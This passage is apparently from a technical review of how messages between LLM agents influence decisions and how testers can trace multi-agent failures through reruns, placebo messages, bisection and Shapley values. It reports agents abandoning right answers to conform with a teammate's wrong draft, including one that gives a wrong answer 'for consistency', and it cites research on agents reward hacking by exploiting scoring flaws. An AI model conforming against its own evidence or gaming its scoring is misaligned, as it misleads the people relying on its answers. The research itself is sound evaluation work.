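Sending only the answer gave 38.8%. That looks better, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

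Overall accuracy does not show most of the message's effect, because gains and losses largely cancel out. Across the 720 MedQA pairs in which at least one of the three copies had started wrong, the full message led receivers to give 86 right answers they would otherwise have missed and to miss 75 they would otherwise have given, a net gain of 11, or 1.5 percentage points. When both agents started wrong, receivers corrected 11 of 436 answers on a second look without a message, but only two with the full message.

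These receivers were easier to correct than to mislead. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found the opposite in four open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) on seven sets of questions. Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Qu and colleagues simulated several peers who agreed with one another, while Li and colleagues used one real message at a time. Li and colleagues also tested correction only on questions that another copy of the same model had answered correctly, so the receiver was probably capable of answering them correctly too.

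### When a wrong message replaces a right answer

A receiver that abandons a right answer may have been guessing. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* by giving the receiver enough evidence to answer by itself. One agent wrote a draft, and the receiver read it with the relevant passages or database description and gave the final answer. They tested five receiving models on five sets of tasks, and counted a question as solvable if the receiver got it right from the evidence alone in at least two of three runs.

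Drafts turned 297 of 2,667 right answers wrong, or 11%. The worst result among the 25 combinations of model and task was for Kimi K2.6 writing database queries, where it lost 24 of 75 right answers (32%). These rates include questions on which the draft was right. Gong and colleagues looked only at wrong drafts in a separate test on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. GPT-4o-mini lost 17 of 64 right answers with the draft and one of 64 without it.

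The drafts also corrected mistakes. This table shows both effects for GPT-4o-mini:

| Task | Wrong drafts | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD (database queries) | 61% | 12 of 58 | 14 of 92 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 50% | 21 of 159 | 8 of 41 |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 44% | 9 of 77 | 23 of 83 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (multi-step questions) | 13% | 1 of 67 | 29 of 53 |

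The drafts clearly helped on 2WikiMultihopQA, where most of them were right, but did more harm than good on HotpotQA. Averaged over tasks and receivers, their effect was −0.6 points (confidence interval −4.1 to 3.3). A tester who saw only that average might think the receivers had ignored the drafts.

Gong and colleagues checked 82 lost answers, and 77 (94%) matched the particular wrong answer in the draft, so the receivers weren't simply confused. The researchers then had another model rewrite each draft to support the opposite conclusion while keeping its format and most of its evidence. In all 11 combinations they tested, accuracy fell when the rewrite made a right conclusion wrong and rose when it made a wrong one right.

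Those rewrites also changed some of the reasoning. In a stricter test, Gong and colleagues changed only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it. GPT-4o-mini then abandoned 12 of 48 right answers on MuSiQue and 9 of 81 on HotpotQA. DeepSeek V3.2 gave similar results, but Kimi K2.6 changed few answers. On database queries, the three models together changed only one answer in 113. Changing only the conclusion can therefore change the receiver's answer, depending on the model and the task.

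The receivers' written reasoning often mentions the relevant evidence, even when their answer contradicts it. Asked which of two film directors comes from the United States, DeepSeek wrote that one was born in Connecticut and the other in Hong Kong, remarked that its teammate "oddly picks" the latter, and then gave the teammate's answer "for consistency". Two people who read 60 such explanations from DeepSeek and Kimi agreed that nearly all cited the right evidence before giving the wrong answer. A tester who looked only for a mention of the evidence would wrongly conclude that the receiver had relied on it.

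### Whether the sender's name matters

Gong and colleagues presented the same wrong drafts as a teammate's work, as the output of an unverified tool, or with no source. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini gave up 25% to 28% of its right answers in all three conditions. Zhu likewise found almost no average effect from changing the sender's name.

Other experiments did find an effect. Qu and colleagues report that labelling a peer as an authority makes models more likely to choose its answer, whether or not that answer is right. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes games in which agents exchange messages before choosing a move. Meaningless text made one model's choices 7.4 points steadier when it was presented as plain text, but 8.2 points less steady when it was presented as the partner's words.

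The labels "teammate" and "unverified tool" may not differ enough in status to change an answer. A message from "the head of compliance" might influence the payment agent more. The games also show that a placebo isn't always inert, since the effect of meaningless text on an agent can depend on who seems to have written it.

### Making the receiver more careful

In the experiments so far, telling the receiver to be more sceptical usually reduces the benefit of messages as well as the harm.

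Zhu tested two instructions to the executor on 192 of the coordinators' messages. Telling it to treat advice as evidence rather than an order lowered violations by 9.4 points and task completion by 17.7 points. Telling it to check the requirements first lowered both by 8.9 points. Li and colleagues asked receivers to test each claim in the message against the question before deciding. With full reasoning on MedQA, preservation rose from 42% to 67% but correction fell from 80% to 57%, so the average of the two hardly changed.

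*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports the same trade-off in tests of 23 open-weight models. When several peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers to multiple-choice questions and 71.0% to factual questions without options. Six methods of making models more resistant lay along a single curve, so models that resisted wrong peers more were generally less likely to learn from right ones.

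Removing only the bad messages would avoid the trade-off, if something could identify them. Gong and colleagues worked out how accurate such a detector would have to be. On database queries, removing a wrong draft raised accuracy by 10.9 points on average, while removing a right one cost 20.7. The detector therefore has to be right about at least

$$\frac{20.7}{10.9 + 20.7} \approx 66\%$$

of the drafts it flags. On 2WikiMultihopQA, removing a wrong draft gained only 1.7 points and removing a right one cost 25.4, so the threshold is 94%. When they used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector, 92% of the drafts it flagged on database queries were wrong, comfortably above the threshold. On 2WikiMultihopQA the figure was 35%, so removing the flagged drafts would probably do more harm than good.

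### Removing one kind of information

The experiments above alter a whole message or its conclusion. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (Chun and Ahmed, 2026) instead removed one kind of content from every message. Chun and Ahmed read 400 records of agents' discussions and defined five categories: answers, reasoning, verification (checking an answer), references to another agent's work, and statements that an answer is unchanged. A language model then labelled each passage in 41,330 discussions.

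One study ran five kinds of team, each with three agents and up to three rounds of discussion, on mathematics, general questions and code. In each test, the researchers masked every passage in one category before the other agents could read it. As a control, they masked randomly chosen text of the same average length. With the code-tuned version of the model, the control changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points in any combination of team and task.

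Chun and Ahmed's results are mixed, although they conclude that reasoning and verification are critical. With the general-purpose model on mathematics, removing reasoning lowered accuracy by 18.6 points in a team whose agents took turns in assigned roles, but raised it by 18.1 points in a similar team without roles. The average change across the five teams was −1.1 points. Removing verification from the code-tuned model's discussions raised average accuracy on all three kinds of task, by 2.9 to 5.8 points.

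Some of the largest figures also can't be taken literally. In one team working on code, removing statements that an answer was unchanged reportedly raised accuracy by 70.4 points from a baseline of 34.9%, which would give 105%. Fewer than 1% of that team's messages contained such a statement. The figure may be a relative change, or it may cover only some of the runs. Either way, it casts doubt on the other changes in the same table. The average for reasoning is also too small to support a general rule.

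Chun and Ahmed then required agents to include reasoning, verification and references, and asked them to try again if anything was missing. This recovered up to 86% of the failures on questions that the team had answered correctly before the experimenters removed information. A high rate isn't surprising for these questions, since the team had already answered them correctly once. On questions that the team had failed both before and after the removal, average recovery ranged from 4% to 30%. Because Chun and Ahmed applied the method only to failures, these rates can't show how many right answers it would make wrong.

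### How far the results reach

| Study | Change to the message | What the tester scores | Models that receive the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Hide it or replace it with a placebo | One choice among three actions | Four, including Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Li and colleagues | Send the answer alone or with reasoning | One revised answer | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B |
| Gong and colleagues | Hide it or reverse its conclusion | One answer based on evidence | Five, including GPT-4o-mini |
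| Chun and Ahmed | Remove one category of content throughout | The team's final answer | Two versions of Qwen2.5-32B |

The percentages from these studies aren't comparable because the designs measure different things. Zhu gives the best estimate of how delivering a message affects an action, because a program checks the consequences. Li and colleagues and Gong and colleagues separate help from harm more clearly, because they know whether the receiver was right before receiving the message. In those three studies, the receiver makes one decision and nobody replies. Only Chun and Ahmed let the discussion continue, so the effects they measured include all the agents' responses over several rounds, which makes the causes harder to separate.

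All four studies use artificial tasks or standard test questions. Gong and colleagues always supply the right evidence, whereas in practice a payment agent might get an incomplete warehouse record. Zhu chose how many tasks would need a message, so the results can't show how often messages help or harm in real offices. All four are recent preprints, and no independent group has replicated their results.

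There is little evidence from the strongest current models. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) tested older commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The models rated a political recall on a scale where negative scores mean opposition. Ten comments in favour of the recall raised the average score from −0.18 to −0.01, and Claude's score from −0.11 to +0.16. Ten comments against it had less effect, perhaps because the models already leaned against it.

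Researchers have begun to run controlled experiments on newer models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studies agents that exploit flaws in their scoring instead of doing the task. Its main experiments used 16,129 agents running a smaller GPT-5.6 model, and later ones repeated the key conditions with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers recorded their sample sizes, analyses and predictions before each experiment, which guards against the problem with Zhu's follow-up, where the analysis was chosen after the first results. The paper covers how a behaviour starts and spreads in a group, which is a broader question than how one message affects one decision.

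## Searching a whole run for the factors that mattered

The tests so far start with a suspect, such as the returns report. After an unexplained failure, a tester may have 64 messages and no suspect, and testing every message thoroughly could take tens of thousands of continuations. An automated search spends a little effort on every candidate and most of its effort on the few that look promising. It has four stages:

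1. List the inputs, messages, tool results and decisions that could have affected the outcome.
2. Screen them with cheap checks or a few continuations each.
3. Test the survivors with repeated continuations and a rerun control for each restart point.
4. Confirm the result on fresh runs that played no part in the search.

### Drawing up a shortlist

The tester can drop a message from the list if it couldn't have affected the outcome, for example because it arrived after the payment. A message that the payment agent never received may still matter, because another agent may have read it and passed the information on.

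The list of factors to test should include inputs as well as messages. If two agents report from the same forged receipt, a search that only reruns the agents would miss the forgery, because both would make the same mistake again. Changing the receipt would show that it caused the mistake.

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* ranks methods of tracing a result to its source by the strength of their evidence. Signs of progress in the transcript are the weakest evidence, links between an answer and the information behind it are stronger, and reruns are the strongest. The weaker methods use fewer resources, so they are useful for deciding what to rerun first.

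Luan and colleagues built this kind of screen into SymTrace, their software for recording and restarting runs. Simple rules flag a step if, for example, it repeats an earlier action, carries on after an unresolved error, or claims success after an action failed. A language model then confirms or rejects each flag. SymTrace restarts the run at the first step that scores above a threshold and adds an instruction describing the problem. The table compares this method with other ways of rerunning the same 536 failed runs.

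| What they reran | Attempts | Runs that then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| From the last step, with a general instruction to check it | 1 | 1.3% |
| From a random step, with the same instruction | 1 | 3.7% |
| The whole task, with no guidance | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| From the flagged step, with a description of the problem | 1 | 20.1% |

The flagged steps had both a better location and a better instruction, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A success also doesn't prove that anything was repaired. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the agents failed because the web pages they extracted didn't contain the data. In a full rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said it relied on general historical patterns. The scoring program counted the run as a success even though the agents still hadn't found the data.

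### Redrawing one step at a time

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, searches a run by intervening on each step in turn, and it offers five interventions. Shah describes the method for a single agent, but the same procedure works in a multi-agent system if each message is treated as a step.

| Intervention | Example in the refund system |
|---|---|
| Redraw an action | The returns agent writes its report again from the same information |
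| Force an action | The tester supplies the returns report |
| Replace an observation | The warehouse database gives a different answer |
| Edit the context | The tester removes an earlier remark from the payment agent's history |
| Change the policy | Another model takes over from this step onward |

The search uses only the redraw, which changes nothing but the randomness in the agent's decision. For each step, the tester keeps everything before it, lets the agent decide again, and continues the run to the end many times. The step's effect is the fall in the failure rate compared with the recorded run.

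This measure is complicated by the fact that later steps depend on earlier ones, so redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. Suppose a greeting agent welcomes the customer, the returns agent writes a report, the policy agent writes another, and the payment agent then decides. The greeting has no effect on the later steps. Each time an agent writes a report, the report has a 0.3 probability of being wrong, and the payment agent pays only if both reports support the claim. In the recorded run, both reports were wrong.

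| Step redrawn | Chance of a wrong refund | Fall from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Returns report | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Policy report | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Payment decision | 1.00 | 0 |

The greeting seems to matter more than the policy report, because redrawing it gives both reporting agents another chance to be right. Shah's solution is to select the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is the policy report. The rule correctly skips the greeting, but it also skips the returns report, even though the wrong refund required both reports. If the policy agent had written first, the rule would have selected the returns report instead. It finds the last step where another draw could have prevented the failure, which may not be where the worst mistake occurred. Shah also divides the effect between steps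 with Shapley values.

The step the rule selects can also depend on the number of continuations. Suppose the payment agent refuses 10% of the time even when both reports support the claim. If the tester redraws the agent's decision 20 times and gets two refusals, the interval for the fall includes zero, and the rule selects the policy report. With 200 redraws and 20 refusals, the interval excludes zero, and the rule selects the payment decision. A tester can avoid this by choosing a minimum effect in advance, such as 20 percentage points, and selecting the latest step whose effect clearly exceeds it.

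Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step process in which the middle step decided the outcome. The rule correctly identified that step, and redrawing the last step had no significant effect. Artificial processes are useful for finding errors in the method because the right answer is known, but they don't show how often the rule is right about real failures.

### Comparing a message with its alternatives

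The greeting looks important above because the tester compares redrawn runs with a recorded run in which both reports happened to be wrong. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, avoid this by redrawing the later steps on both sides of the comparison. Their method, C3, continues the run several times after each message that it samples from the same history, and compares each message's average result with that of the others. With $n$ messages and the same number of continuations for each, the score of message $j$ is

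$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\hat Q_k$$

where $\hat Q_j$ is the average outcome after message $j$. Chen and colleagues use these scores to train agents. A tester investigating a failure would include the recorded message among the alternatives. In the refund example, with enough samples, the scores would be:

| Message or decision | Failure rate with the recorded version | Average over alternatives | Difference |
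|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 9% | 9% | 0 points |
| Returns report | 30% | 9% | 21 points |
| Policy report | 100% | 30% | 70 points |
| Payment decision | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Both reports now have an effect, and the greeting has none. The policy report gets a larger share only because it came later, when the returns report was already wrong.

Like redrawing, C3 misses a mistake that the returns agent would make every time, so the tester has to supply a correct report to find it. Withholding the message instead would also measure the effect of receiving no report. Chen and colleagues show that this shifts the scores of an agent's alternatives by the same amount, which keeps their order. But the shift differs between agents, so a search that withholds messages may rank messages from different agents in the wrong order.

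The scores are noisy. If the results of single continuations have variance $\sigma^2$ and each message gets $c$ continuations, the variance of a score due to chance in the continuations is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{c}\times\frac{n}{n-1}$$

With four messages, four continuations each and a failure rate near 50%, the standard error is 29 percentage points. That may be acceptable in training, which averages over thousands of messages, but it is far too large for judging one report. Reducing the margin of error to 10 points would take about 130 continuations of each message.

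Finding an influential message is harder in a long chain, even though the formula doesn't include the number of agents. Chen and colleagues split the four continuations of each alternative message into two pairs and checked whether both pairs ranked the alternatives in the same order. At the first step, the rank correlation was 0.64 in a two-agent chain but 0.01 in a ten-agent chain, where the ranking was essentially random. This was mainly because the real differences between alternatives almost disappeared in the longer chain (their variance fell from 0.077 to 0.003), though the noise also roughly doubled. Based on these figures, the ten-agent chain would need roughly 200 continuations of each alternative, instead of four, to match the reliability of the two-agent chain.

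A model that predicts the result of the continuations is a poor substitute for running them, though it might help with screening. In the two-agent chain, Chen and colleagues trained such a model on the runs that C3 had collected. Its rankings correlated at 0.29 with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations per message. C3's rankings, from only four continuations, correlated at 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two such references.

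### Repairs that succeed by luck

Some methods look for a change that turns the failure into a success. *CausalFlow* asks a language model for $K$ small corrections to a step and gives the step a score of 1 if any of them works:

$$\mathrm{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \le K}\; \mathbb{1}[\text{the run succeeds with correction } k]$$

Each extra attempt gives the run another chance to succeed by luck. In SymTrace, 6.9% of failures recovered within up to three whole-task reruns. If every failure were equally likely to recover and the attempts were independent, that would mean about 2.4% per attempt and 11% within five. The problem would be much worse in *ReplayRCA*, where 27.7% of unchanged continuations succeeded. The table shows how often a correction with no effect would pass at these two recovery rates.

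| Success rate of an unchanged rerun | At least one success in 3 | At least one in 5 | At least two in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 7% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 27.7% | 62% | 80% | 19% |

Searching more steps makes this worse. At the lower rate, with three corrections per step, a search of 20 irrelevant steps would flag at least one about 76% of the time. The remedy is to subtract the success rate of unchanged continuations from that of an equal number of corrected ones.

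*CausalFlow* used three corrections per step on single-agent tasks and reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). None of its comparison methods restarted the run at the same step with nothing changed, so it is unknown how many repairs happened by chance. On programming problems, asking the model to revise its answer repaired 80% of failures, against 41% for *CausalFlow*, but rewrote much more of the code.

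On two sets of web-research tasks, *CausalFlow* used a language model to predict whether a corrected run would succeed, instead of continuing the run. When the researchers checked samples of these repairs by hand, about 9% were wrong on one set and 14% on the other. The model that wrote the corrections could also see the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate on one of the sets by 21 percentage points, from 21.9%, so most of the repairs there may have depended on the model seeing the answer.

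### Testing a suspected mistake

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a specific explanation of a failure instead of trying corrections everywhere. Agents on long tasks often abandon one plan and make another, so a single run can contain several attempts, each with its own mistake. *DoVer* uses a language model to divide the run wherever the agents made a new plan. For each attempt, the model identifies a suspected mistake and writes a correction, which changes either the plan or an instruction from the coordinating agent to another agent. *DoVer* then restarts the run from the corrected step three times.

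It counts the explanation as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed. Otherwise, it checks whether the agents followed the correction. If they followed it in at least two runs and the task still made little progress, the explanation is refuted. If they followed it and the task advanced by at least one important step, the explanation is partly confirmed. All other cases are inconclusive.

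| Tasks | Attempts tested | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks from AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

Checking whether the agents followed the correction prevents some wrong conclusions. In one case, *DoVer* told a web-browsing agent to jump to the end of an article to find a link to a research paper. The agent had no tool for jumping to the end, so it scrolled down one screen. The run failed, but that was not evidence against the explanation. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, *DoVer* solved three cases that had been inconclusive. In another case, *DoVer* told the browsing agent to open a file that it had already opened. The agent did so, the run still failed,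 and *DoVer* classed the case as refuted.

Requiring two successes in three is stricter than requiring one, but *DoVer* has no rerun control either. Ma and colleagues did compare it with two methods that ask the agents to reconsider their final answer. Neither method rescued any of the 26 failures on the mixed GAIA tasks, while 17.6% of the runs on those tasks succeeded with *DoVer*'s corrections. The comparison shows that late corrections rarely help on these tasks, but not how many runs would have succeeded if *DoVer* had restarted them at the same points without a correction.

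A correction can also fix a run at a step that didn't cause the error. If the tester tells the payment agent to check the warehouse database before paying, the agent will find that the item never came back and won't issue the refund, even though the mistake was in the returns report. This repair is useful to the shop, but to find the source of the wrong information, the tester has to change the report itself.

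### Ranking agents by their influence

Developers sometimes need to know which agent deserves the most attention, for example because safety checks on every agent would be too slow. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much the final output changes when one agent's output changes. For each typical request, a language model rewrites one agent's output to be as different as possible while remaining a valid reply to what the agent received. The rest of the system then runs again with the new output.

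*CAIR* measures changes in text with embeddings. If $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the output change is

$$OC = d(\text{final}, \text{final}') - AF \times d(\text{agent}, \text{agent}')$$

The first term is the change in the final output. The second term, which is subtracted, is the size of the tester's alteration multiplied by $AF$, the share of agent activations that hadn't finished when the tester made the alteration. For an alteration at the second of four activations, $AF$ is 3/4.

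The workflow change, $WC$, is the edit distance between the original and new sequences of agents, meaning the number of additions, removals and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The influence score is

$$0.6 \times OC + 0.4 \times WC$$

Testers can change the two weights. If an agent acts more than once, *CAIR* keeps its highest score.

The formula gives later agents higher scores for the same changes. Suppose a rewritten returns report and a rewritten payment decision both differ from the originals by 0.5, and both change the final output by 0.5. The returns agent acts first of three, so its $OC$ is 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0. The payment agent acts last, so its $OC$ is 0.5 − 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.33. The two terms of the score may also be on very different scales. If $WC$ is a plain count, one extra call to a warehouse agent adds 0.4 to the score, more than the 0.2 that the payment agent's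 output change contributes.

Giloni and colleagues tested *CAIR* on 30 workflows with a total of 230 functions. In ten workflows the agents act in a fixed sequence, in ten a coordinator chooses which agent acts next, and in ten a router sends each request down one of several fixed paths. The table shows how often each method agreed with a reference ranking on the most influential agent. The competing method, eigenvector centrality, uses only the connections between agents.

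| Workflow | *CAIR* | Eigenvector centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 35% | 48% |
| Coordinator | 100% | 100% |
| Router | 93% | 0% |
| All | 76% | 49% |

*CAIR* matched the full reference ranking in 29% of cases, compared with 9% for the connection-based method. The perfect scores in the second row are unremarkable, because a method that ignores the content of every message also gets them.

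The reference ranking is the main weakness of this evaluation. Nobody knew the agents' true influence, so Giloni and colleagues ran each function on 150 requests and trained a statistical model to predict the final output from the change each agent made to its input. They then used SHAP, a standard tool for explaining predictions, to estimate how much each agent contributed to the model's predictions. The researchers never changed an agent's output to build this reference, so it measures association, like the figures from the shop's logs, and agreement with it is weak evidence that *CAIR* has found the real causes.

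In a more informative, practical test on nine workflows, Giloni and colleagues applied checks for toxic text only to the half of the agents that *CAIR* ranked highest. Compared with checking every agent, this cut running time by 28% and lowered the rate of non-toxic output by about 5%. Choosing agents by the reference ranking saved about as much time but lowered the rate by 11%. Checking a random half of the agents would have been a useful further comparison.

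*CAIR* runs each alteration once, with no rerun control, so ordinary variation between runs also counts as influence. When a new request arrives, *CAIR* finds the most similar request it has already analysed and reuses that request's ranking. This is fast enough for a system in daily use, but it doesn't analyse the new run itself.

### Testing messages in groups

If only one message matters, testing messages in groups is much faster than testing them separately. Suppose the payment agent reads 64 messages before it decides, and one of them causes the wrong refund. The tester replaces half of them with placebos and restarts the run at the decision. If the failures mostly stop, the harmful message is among the 32 replaced messages. Otherwise it is among the other 32. The tester then splits that group in the same way, and after six rounds only one message is left. Programmers use the same method,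 called bisection, to find which change to a program introduced a fault.

Because an agent's behaviour can vary between runs, each round needs repeats. Suppose the payment agent makes the mistake 90% of the time with the harmful message and 10% of the time without it. With five continuations per round and a majority vote, the tester picks the wrong half a little less than 1% of the time. All six rounds are then correct about 95% of the time. The search takes 30 continuations, compared with 320 for testing each message five times.

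Bisection works less well when several messages matter. In the refund example, replacing either wrong report would stop the payment. If the two reports are in different halves, the search follows one half and never finds the other report. If two messages are each enough to cause the failure, replacing only one of them doesn't prevent it, and the search can go wrong in the first round. Testing both halves each time reveals these problems but takes twice as many runs. If replacing one half stops the failures and replacing the other doesn't, the search can continue. If both replacements stop them, or neither does, the tester needs a method that handles combinations of messages.

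The tester should include some valid claims here too, because an agent that has lost 32 messages at once may simply stop acting.

A tester can also bisect a run by time, restarting halfway through to see whether the failure is still avoidable. If it is, the tester next restarts from a later point, and otherwise from an earlier one. Without redrawing every step, this finds the same point as Shah's rule, but only if the chance of failure never falls as the run goes on. Agents sometimes get into trouble, recover and get into trouble again, in which case the search may settle on the wrong point.

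Testers can also remove random groups of messages many times and fit a simple statistical model to the results. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes ContextCite, which does this with the pieces of text a model has read. Because the groups overlap, the results can reveal combinations that tests of single pieces miss.

Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris introduced in 1991 for slow computer simulations, also tests each factor in different surroundings. The tester starts with all the messages as recorded and corrects them one at a time in a random order, noting the outcome after every correction. They then return to the start and repeat the process in other random orders. A message's effect in one order is

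$$EE_i = Y_{\text{after correcting } i} - Y_{\text{before correcting } i}$$

With $k$ messages and $r$ orders, this takes $r(k+1)$ runs if the tester runs each combination once. In the refund example, correcting either wrong report stops the payment, and correcting the other afterwards changes nothing. Each report therefore has an effect of −1 in about half the orders and 0 in the rest. The average shows that the report matters, and the large spread shows that its effect depends on something else. A harmless message would have an effect of zero in every order.

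Morris designed the method for simulations that always give the same result for the same settings. Users often average the sizes of the effects and ignore their signs, so that increases and decreases don't cancel. With language-model agents, this can make random variation look like influence. If the payment agent pays half the time at random, two runs differ half the time even when the message has no effect, so the message's average effect size is 0.5, the same as for the wrong reports above. The tester can keep the signs, which lets the noise average out, or repeat every combination enough times to make the noise small.

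The tester must also decide what happens to messages they don't correct. If those messages stay as recorded, the results show only how the final reader responds. If the other agents write them again, the results include the agents' responses to each correction, but a message on the list may have different content or never appear.

### What a search costs

The table gives the number of continuations for a run with 64 candidate messages. The repeat counts for redrawing, bisection and Morris screening are illustrative.

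| Method | Repeats | Continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Five in each of six rounds | 30 |
| *CAIR* | One altered version of each message | 64 |
| *CausalFlow* | Up to three corrections of each message | Up to 192 |
| Morris screening | Ten random orders, one run per combination | 650 |
| C3 | Four alternatives, each continued four times | 1,024 |
| Redrawing each step | 20 of each | 1,280 |

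*DoVer* needs only three continuations for each possible mistake, because a language model has already narrowed the search using the transcript. If that model picks the wrong step, *DoVer* never tests the right one.

Continuations also take longer in longer runs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this as a limitation of C3, since the cost grows with both the length of the run and the number of messages. Giloni and colleagues work out the total for *CAIR*. If a run has $J$ agent activations and the tester alters each one once, the work comes to about

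$$\frac{J(J+1)}{2}$$

activations, including the calls that write the altered outputs. Doubling the length of the run therefore roughly quadruples the work. Their longest analysis covered 13 activations and took about 24 minutes. They estimate that 15 requests with 70 activations each would take about a week. With 20 continuations of each alteration instead of one, the same analysis would take more than four months if the continuations ran one at a time.

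Screening reduces the cost but can discard the real cause. Suppose a tester screens 40 messages with 20 altered and 20 unchanged continuations each, then keeps the eight messages with the largest apparent effects. If only one message matters, its chance of surviving depends heavily on the size of its effect:

| Failure rate with the original message | Failure rate with the altered message | Chance of surviving the screen |
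|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | About 99% |
| 21% | 5% | About 70% |
| 10% | 5% | About 36% |

The screen takes 1,600 continuations. Testing the eight messages it keeps for a 5-point effect takes another 6,880, so the total is 8,480, compared with 34,400 without screening. But a screen this small would discard a message with a 5-point effect about two times in three, so it suits a search for one or two large causes. When the tester expects many small ones, the screen needs more repeats, and most of the saving disappears.

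The final confirmation should include runs that originally succeeded, along with unchanged reruns of them as controls. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each with nothing changed, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. Without a control, a tester who tried a harmless correction on those runs would have concluded that the correction caused more than half of the reruns to fail.

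## When several messages cause an outcome together

In the refund run, the shop required both reports to be favourable, so correcting either wrong report would have stopped the payment. If one favourable report had been enough, correcting either report alone would not have stopped it. A tester who changes one message at a time would blame each report in full under the first rule and neither under the second, although the two reports produced the refund together in both cases.

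### When the failure needs both reports

As in the earlier redrawing example, each redrawn report is independently wrong with probability 0.3, and both recorded reports were wrong. The tester can now keep both reports, one of them or neither, and have the agents rewrite the rest. This table gives the chance of a wrong refund for each choice.

| Reports kept as recorded | Refund needs both reports | Refund needs only one |
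|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Returns report only | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Policy report only | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Under the first rule, redrawing both reports cuts the failure rate from 1.00 to 0.09, a joint effect of 0.91. Redrawing only one report cuts it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two separate effects add up to 1.40, but the failure rate can't fall by more than 1. If each report is instead redrawn after the other, the rate falls only from 0.30 to 0.09, and the two effects of 0.21 add up to 0.42, which is less than the joint effect.

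The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages over the orders in which the tester could make the changes. The returns report gets 0.70 if it changes first and 0.21 if it changes second:

$$\phi_{\text{returns}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70 + 0.21) = 0.455$$

The policy report gets the same, and the two shares add up to 0.91.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the calculation in another form, which separates each report's own effect from the joint effect. When both reports have been redrawn, restoring either wrong report alone adds 0.21 to the failure rate. Restoring both adds 0.91, so 0.49 appears only when the two are wrong together. The difficulty lies in dividing this 0.49, and the Shapley value gives each report half of it plus its own 0.21.

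Shah tested Causal Agent Replay on an artificial process with this structure and a third step that had no effect. The simulated values for the first two steps were 0.44 and 0.45, while the exact value for each was 0.455. All three simulated values added up to 0.909, so the irrelevant step must have received between 0.01 and 0.03 by chance.

### When one wrong report is enough

Under the second rule, the payment agent pays if either report supports the claim. Redrawing one report changes nothing, because the other wrong report still produces the refund. Redrawing both cuts the failure rate from 1.00 to 0.51. A report therefore gets 0 if it changes first and 0.49 if it changes second, and its Shapley value is

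$$\phi_{\text{returns}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 0.49) = 0.245$$

The interaction is now −0.49. Restoring either wrong report alone adds 0.49, but restoring both adds no more than that.

Developers often build this kind of redundancy into multi-agent systems by giving two agents the same job as a safeguard. Jiang and colleagues point out that if two agents supply equivalent information, removing either one leaves the other still supplying it, so a test that removes one agent at a time underestimates the contribution of both.

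### Estimating Shapley values for a long run

With $n$ messages, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the failure rate when the tester keeps the messages in the set $S$ as recorded and redraws the others. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the messages in $S$ come before message $i$. An exact calculation needs the failure rate for every combination of kept messages, and *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, gives the number of combinations as $2^n$. Twenty messages have about a million combinations, so running 20 continuations for each combination would take about 21 million continuations.

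Testers therefore sample from the possible orders. They pick a random order, start with every message redrawn, restore the recorded messages one by one in that order, and note how much the failure rate changes each time. They repeat this with other orders and average the changes for each message. With 20 messages, each order passes through 21 combinations, so 100 orders with 20 continuations per combination take 100 × 21 × 20 = 42,000 continuations. This is far fewer than testing every combination would take, but still more than most testers can run to investigate one failure.

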